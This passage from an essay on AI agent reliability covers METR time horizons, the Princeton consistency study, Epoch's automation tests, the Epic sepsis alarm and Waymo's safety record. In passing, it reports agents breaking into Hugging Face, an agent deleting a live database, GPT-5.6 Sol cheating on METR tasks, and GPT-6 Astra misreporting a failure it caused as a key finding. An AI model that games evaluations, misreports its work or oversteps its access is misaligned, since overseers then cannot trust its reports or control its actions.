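| AI-written code at Anthropic | Yes | Some of it | Partly, to an unknown extent |
| Retail trading agents | Within trading | For some customers, and for the market if many sell together | Unknown |
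| Andon Labs' 15 online businesses | Yes | No, with $1,000 each | Mostly |

Agents that handle payments usually end up in the same position as Andon Labs' businesses, because a careful owner caps what they can spend. Cowbell's policy suggests that insurers expect small firms to let agents go further, but the fact that a policy is on sale is not evidence that those deployments succeed.

### What would count as a counterexample

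None of these candidates settles the question, partly because nobody has yet set the thresholds that a fair test needs. The exact numbers are open to argument, but something like the following would do:

- Users regularly give the agent new kinds of work that its developer has not tested separately.
- A day of its unreviewed actions could seriously injure someone or cause $100,000 of harm that nobody can undo, even with every cap and backup in place.
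- No person reviews at least 95% of those consequential actions before they take effect.
- It runs for a year, and an outside auditor who knows the total number of actions finds that it does no more harm than the people or the supervised system it replaced.

The last condition matters because a company can always deploy an agent recklessly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were general, dangerous and unsupervised, but they don't count as a success. A year is also a modest requirement, because at 10,000 actions a month, a year without a disaster would show only that the disaster rate is probably below one in 40,000 actions.

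Even with thresholds, Narayanan's defenders could explain away a success, for instance by calling a trading agent narrow because it only trades, or a coding agent supervised because an engineer approved the plan. Such descriptions are sometimes correct: a spending cap does limit the loss, and if removing it would make the deployment unacceptable, the company has given up some stakes.

The defenders should describe failures in the same way. If a trading agent is narrow because it only trades, then the Replit agent that deleted a live database was narrow because it only wrote software, and the claim loses one of its best illustrations. If approving a plan counts as supervision, many agents that caused damage were supervised too. Likewise, Narayanan's opponents can't count all of Anthropic's AI-written code as unreviewed when the company says engineers review it.

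Anthropic could do more than anyone else to settle the matter by publishing what share of changes reach its live systems without a person reading them, and how often those changes cause serious failures compared with changes people read.

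## Is reliability rising as fast as capability?

Until a company publishes such figures, the best evidence comes from tests. If general agents are becoming reliable as fast as they are becoming capable, deployers will soon not need to give up generality, autonomy or high stakes. Researchers broadly agree that agents can do far more than a year ago, but their results seem to disagree about whether agents have also become more reliable.

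### Measuring reliability apart from success

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for a language-model agent. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. The conditions also vary, because users can ask for anything and the software and data around the agent keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use twelve simpler measures, each scored from 0 to 1, grouped under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

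| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change | Reword each instruction five ways, alter data formats and tool interfaces, and make tools fail with a probability of 20% |
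| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Have a language model look for violations in the record of each run |

Outcome consistency is the measure that matters most for the two-of-three claim. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

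Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time. It scores 1.0 if it always solves the same 70% of tasks, but an erratic agent with a 70% chance on every task scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. Given five attempts at a task, the erratic agent has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. It would suit a mathematician who can keep the one proof that passes a checker, but it would be unsafe in a refund department, where every attempt takes effect.

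Five attempts are too few to estimate p precisely, and this makes erratic agents look better than they are. The erratic agent would succeed on all five attempts at some tasks by chance, so it would score about 0.33 on average instead of its true 0.16.

The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 95% confident scores 0.998 if it succeeds and 0.098 if it fails, so confident mistakes greatly lower the score.

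The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays out of it because the average would hide rare disasters.

### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 tasks from tau-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service and lets the agent change bookings and issue refunds. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks in tau-bench because other researchers had found errors in them.

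Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they allow for other explanations.

The dimensions of reliability changed very differently. Recent models break fewer rules and are much better calibrated (a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence). On tau-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

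Outcome consistency, however, remained low, and even the latest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. To pass doubtful refunds to staff, a shop's agent needs to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Agents got better at this on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

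Some of the apparent unreliability in such tests comes from flawed tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 flawed tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so inconsistency is harder to dismiss as an artefact of bad tasks.

The small overall gain is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the score is calculated. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, which is a third of the total. If an agent's outcome consistency rose from 0.6 to 0.9, that would be a big improvement for anyone deploying it, but the overall score would rise by only about 0.03. Resistance to tool failures was also already near the maximum for most models. The separate results for outcome consistency are better evidence that something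 is lagging.

Consistency scores need some care in interpretation. Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but a weak model that fails the same hard tasks every time also gets a perfect consistency score on them. As models improve from very low to middling scores on a hard benchmark, their consistency can fall while they become more useful.

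The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and they plan to test widely used coding harnesses such as Claude Code later. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

The sample is far too small to establish reliability for high-stakes use. With 26 tasks run five times each, a model with no severe violations in all 130 runs could still have a severe violation rate of about 2%. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

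### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues therefore consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway irrelevant in practice, though they accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent.

This reply works well for people who study agents, but less well for people who deploy them. A shop's refund requests don't get harder each year as models improve. On a fixed job, rising accuracy eventually forces consistency up. An agent with 90% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy must have at least 0.96.

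A small test of a newer model suggests that this is already happening on some routine work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. With three runs per task, these totals mean that it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, for an outcome consistency between 0.92 and 0.96. If its five failures had fallen at random, the expected score would have been about 0.8. This test is too small to overturn Rabanser and colleagues' study of 15 models, but Claude Fable 5.1 is newer than any model they tested, and it behaved more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

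### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

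The 2025 paper found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

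METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is the better guide for anyone thinking of letting an agent work unsupervised. Metavert read these figures from METR's data file in October 2026. They come from the task set METR used before a major update in November.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
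| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is between four and ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Metavert points out that the gap is not closing. But if the ratio stays the same, the 80% horizon still doubles every time the 50% horizon does. On METR's fitted curves, Opus 4.5 would fail about 23% of one-hour tasks and Mythos Preview about 9%, and the two models came out five months apart. The uncertainty is large, since the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview could be anything from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, but reliability does seem to be improving.

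An agent with an 80% success rate on one-hour tasks might always solve the same four in five, or it might have an 80% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a partial answer for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore falls between the two cases, with an outcome consistency of at least two-thirds on these tasks.

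For high-stakes work, a deployer would want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives a horizon of three to four minutes for Mythos Preview and about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Such a large difference between models released two months apart mostly shows that the curve is unreliable so far from the data, but both horizons are far shorter than the headline figures of 12 and 17 hours.

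METR has also been running out of suitable tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly saturated even its expanded task set, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating has made the results even harder to interpret. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these numbers. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work unreviewed, the cheating is more informative than the horizon would have been, because a model that can do long tasks but sometimes only appears to have done them has become more capable without becoming more trustworthy.

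In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton reliability study, said he was not surprised.

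### A research group tries to automate itself

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so software can grade them. Most office work has neither feature. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own work and graded them as it would grade its staff.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

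In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The researchers say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a supervisor who read only the conclusion could easily have believed.

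Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

A piece of work can improve a great deal and still be unusable, because it has to meet all of its requirements. If a report had ten requirements and a model met each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it would still miss at least one about two times in three. Progress measured by finished tasks can therefore look slow for a long time and then suddenly speed up. There are early signs of this. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates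 that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in a separate test on freelance projects, the share an agent completed at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

Epoch's results also suggest that the improvement in calibration may not extend to more open-ended work. Rabanser and colleagues measured it on tasks with definite answers, but in Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's test of whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent research paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

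### How errors add up over many steps

People often explain failures on long tasks by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. If an agent must get n steps right in a row, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A small gain in reliability can therefore matter a lot. An agent that goes from 99% to 99.9% per step has improved by less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on most benchmarks, but it now finishes most 100-step tasks instead of failing most of them. To succeed on 99% of those tasks, it would need 99.99% reliability per step.

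The arithmetic is often too pessimistic because it counts every error as a failure of the whole task, when agents can fix some of their errors. A coding agent that mistypes a command, for example, sees an error message and tries again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Teaching an agent to check its work can therefore help as much as cutting its error rate tenfold.

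METR's figures suggest that agents do better than they would if errors simply compounded. Mythos Preview succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. A 17.4-hour task is 5.6 times as long, so if errors occurred at a constant rate and the model could not repair them, it would succeed on about 29% of such tasks. METR estimates that it succeeds on 50%. One reason is probably that the model repairs some of its errors. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model may reliably complete some long tasks and never complete others.

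Compounding the error rate of each step predicts reliability better when the steps are separate jobs. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task because the problems are unconnected, which also means that solving one gives an agent no chance to fix a mistake in another. If an agent gets each customer's refund right 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong across 100 customers. It also can't undo a mistake that has already taken effect, such as an email sent to the wrong person. In that respect, combining high stakes with long tasks increases the risk of both.

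One error can also cause others, which makes simple compounding too optimistic. If an agent misreads a contract in step three, it may carry out every later step correctly and still get the wrong result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 became hostile and invented facts in long conversations, until Microsoft limited their length. They list how errors accumulate over hours or days of work as an open question, and their tests used much shorter tasks.

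### Where the evidence really conflicts

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three different measurements. METR measures how hard a task an agent can do at a given success rate. The Princeton group measures whether the agent would do the same thing if it repeated the task, and Epoch measures whether a single attempt is good enough to use. An agent's time horizon can double while the agent remains erratic on tasks near the limit of its ability and never writes a report that Epoch would publish.

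They do disagree about what to expect next. METR expects its 99% horizon to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, so the failure rate on any fixed task should keep falling as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that gains in capability don't automatically bring reliability, so agents might keep failing occasionally even on easy tasks unless developers train them for consistency. Neither can rule out the other's view yet, because METR has measured only up to the 80% horizon and the newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested are already out of date. Someone could test this by running each new model hundreds of times on short, easy tasks and checking whether it fails less often than earlier models did.

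METR's view is more hopeful for companies that don't want to give anything up, but it still implies a wait. The failure rate on a fixed task falls tenfold about every one and a half to two years, based on the fitted curves for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and a doubling time of 129 days. The refund shop needed its risk of disaster to fall a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 requests to one in a million. That would take three to four years if disasters became rarer at the same rate as ordinary failures, which nobody has shown. For a shop whose agent only makes ordinary $50 mistakes, one tenfold improvement might be enough.

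## Does narrowing a system make it dependable?

A company that can't wait years for general agents to become reliable could use a narrow system now, but a system with only one task won't necessarily do it well. The eye-screening device performed well, but Epic's sepsis alarm, which had an equally narrow task, performed badly in several outside tests.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so an alarm that warned staff a few hours early could save many lives.

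Epic released its alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software reads each patient's record every 15 minutes, produces a risk score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff if the score crosses a threshold. The alarm can't treat anyone, so its results can show whether a narrow system is accurate, but not whether it can safely act alone.

Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

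The best-known outside test was much less favourable. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, yet it set off alerts in 18% of all stays.

For every 1,000 stays, that means 66 cases of sepsis and 181 patients with alerts. Only 22 of those patients had sepsis, and the other 44 sepsis cases got no alert. The alarm was even less useful because doctors had already spotted many of the 22. Across all the stays studied, it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

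Results at other hospitals varied widely. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### Why the alarm failed and what replaced it

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of that suspicion. Statisticians call this leakage, and it makes a model look good on old records even though its alerts on the ward give doctors no new information.

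Epic also compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels rather than with clinical signs of sepsis. A billing code, for example, records what the hospital charged for and may not show when the patient became ill.

The model also generalised poorly to new hospitals. Even a model that works equally well everywhere can produce far more false alarms for each correct alert where sepsis is rarer. If a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 17% of other patients, about 13% of its alerts are right where 4.1% of patients develop sepsis, but only about 6% are right where 1.8% do. Both sepsis rates come from hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study.

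Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site and on every measure. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's results held up elsewhere.

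The new version caught 60% of sepsis cases in the study partly because the researchers set each site's threshold to reach that figure. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, since Epic advises ignoring scores that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged about 42% of the total.

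The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model locally. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the first.

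The alarm's history shows that a narrow system can fail, but it also gives a reason to prefer narrow systems. The alarm did one thing, so researchers could check it against the patients' records and hospitals could discover the failure. Epic could then fix much of what was wrong.

### Driverless taxis on city streets

Driverless taxis are the largest deployment of narrow AI systems that act alone with lives at stake. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

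To judge its record, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It uses police reports and mileage for ordinary cars in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. It counts all of its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

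The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study used data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies must report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

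A third comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 25.3 million miles.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
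| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | All crashes people would report to police | 68% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Injury claims | 92% fewer |

Waymo and the IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes with different methods, which is reassuring. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain, because Waymo had only about three where it expected about 58. Even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be only about three over the distance it has driven.

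Critics have pointed out several ways in which these comparisons could make the cars look safer than they are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Jang estimates that having no occupants to injure explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurts someone. However, empty cars don't explain the lower number of crashes. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

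The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have hired a sober professional. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers. To check whether Waymo's newer vehicles explained the results, the insurance study also compared them with recent human-driven models and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

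Yarin and Anand (2026), who previously led safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. They want companies to also measure the safety of riders and of people near the car. This is a good reason not to treat crash rates as the whole of safety, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that the cars crash less.

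The results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. The IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they didn't publish their mileage. In July 2026, Electrek put Tesla's total at only 380,000 unsupervised miles. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison, drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of no injury crashes would be weak evidence of safety.

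### Widening the operating domain

A driverless taxi company defines its operating domain by conditions such as roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's cars drive on roads it has mapped beforehand, which analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) raise as a limitation of its safety figures. To enter a new area, the company runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and now operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

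Waymo has expanded faster than it has gathered evidence of safety. It publishes crash comparisons for only five of those areas, because it needs many miles in a place before it can measure crash rates there. The IIHS found early on that Waymo's cars in Austin had a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. With 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, but the early one was too uncertain to show whether the expansion was safe.

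None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, so the figures can't show how the cars would do in Minneapolis in January. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison and where it has recently had the most trouble.

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars were driving into construction zones. In a recall report the next month, it said its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway service later in the year, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter describes these events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

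California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

Waymo also filed two safety recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a fix in late November. It said nobody had been hurt in those incidents. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that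 problem by 6 November.

Keeping a car off freeways is easy because it always has its location, and ordinary software can reject any route that includes one. Keeping it out of roadworks that began an hour ago is much harder because the car has to detect the closure first. The same error that makes it misread the cones also prevents it from detecting that it has left its operating domain. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker, but only if the software detects that the situation is unusual.

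The three cars on Route 101 also show how a narrow system's errors can cluster. Every car in the fleet may misread a closure in the same way, whereas human drivers usually judge it independently.

Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, and Waymo updated its software in late 2025 after its cars failed to stop. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

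Self-driving cars could fail in some of these ways and still have a much better overall record than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally and drive into roadworks. A regulator would need to know how often each group does so per mile. But a low average would do little to reassure road workers if most of the remaining risk fell on them.

The worst failure so far came from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Regulators said Cruise had not initially told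 them about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service, and General Motors left the robotaxi business the following year.

Waymo has so far lost only its freeway service, whereas Cruise lost its entire service. Because Waymo tests and reports on surface streets separately, California could stop the freeway service, where the problems occurred, and leave the rest running. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it has given up autonomy there until it can show that the cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. A company whose agent does many kinds of office work would find it much harder to withdraw only the part that failed unless it had measured each kind of work separately.

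### Specialised models against general ones

The studies of the sepsis alarm and the taxis don't show whether a specialised system is more accurate than a general one, because neither compared its system with a general model doing the same job. Language models in medicine allow a better comparison, because developers have trained some of them specially on medical text, and doctors can put the same questions to those and to general models.

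Specialised models have done surprisingly badly on test questions. *HIVMedQA* (2025) tested how well language models could help clinicians with HIV care. Apart from Google's MedGemma, which often came second, the medically trained models did no better than general ones. The researchers suggest that training on a narrow set of medical papers and notes can weaken a model's broader command of language, which it needs when a case is ambiguous. Some medical models were also not specifically trained to reason through complex cases.

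More recent work on clinical products is disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a paper that, according to its title, found that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. It also cites a reply which, again according to its title, argues that limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of such a comparison.

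The result was different when experts judged answers to doctors' real questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they preferred OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with references to medical research, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rated it higher on accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of verification. Among those who already used OpenEvidence, its highest score was for source quality. Regular users may prefer a familiar style of answer, but they probably also know best what they need on a busy ward.

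Both results can be right. A benchmark usually has a reference answer, so it measures medical knowledge. A doctor with a patient waiting also needs to know where the answer came from, and a tool designed to find and cite good sources may provide that even if its underlying model has no more medical knowledge than a general one. The advantage would then come more from the product's design than from medical training.

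The general models in these comparisons already lag the best available, so the rankings may have changed. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice. Test questions and expert ratings still can't provide that evidence, so researchers would have to measure patient outcomes.

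### Three meanings of "narrow"

People use "narrow" in at least three senses. Narrow training means that developers trained the model on data about one field or task. Narrow permitted use means that people may use the system only for certain patients, places or jobs. Narrow permitted actions means that the system can do only a few things. A system can be narrow in any one of these senses without the others.

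| System | Training | Permitted use | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-screening device | Retinal images | Adults with diabetes and no known eye disease | Refer, rescreen later or ask for a better image |
| Epic's first sepsis alarm | Hospital records | Adult patients at hundreds of different hospitals | Give a score and alert staff |
| Waymo's cars | Driving | Mapped roads in 15 metropolitan areas | Any driving manoeuvre |
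| Medically trained chatbot | Medical text | Almost any medical question | Write any answer |
| Online shop's refund agent | General text | Refund requests | Pay refunds up to a daily cap |

The evidence for narrow training is weakest. Epic trained its first alarm for a single disease and it still failed, and medical training has given language models no consistent advantage. The best evidence for narrow training is Epic's second alarm, which each hospital tuned on local patients. But Epic also changed the statistical method and the definition of sepsis, so nobody can tell how much the tuning helped. Specialised training is still necessary for jobs that general models can't do at all, which probably include driving a taxi.

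The evidence is much better for limiting what a system may be used for, provided that somebody tests the system within those limits and keeps it there. Waymo's record on mapped city streets is the strongest example. Its freeway trouble is consistent with this, since the company had expanded beyond the roads covered by its published safety comparisons. The first sepsis alarm shows that a nominal limit is not enough. It was used only in hospitals with adult patients, but those hospitals differed in ways that mattered, and many health systems adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

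The argument for limiting what a system can do rests mostly on logic, as it did for the refund agent that couldn't delete records. When the sepsis alarm missed a patient, doctors could still diagnose and treat them as they would have without it. The same error rate would have been intolerable in a system that decided who received antibiotics. But limiting a system's actions doesn't make it accurate, and an alarm that is usually wrong still takes up staff time.

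Waymo can't use this protection to the same extent, because the dangerous action is the job itself, as it is in setting insulin doses. Waymo therefore needs stronger evidence of accuracy inside its domain than a system that only sorts messages.

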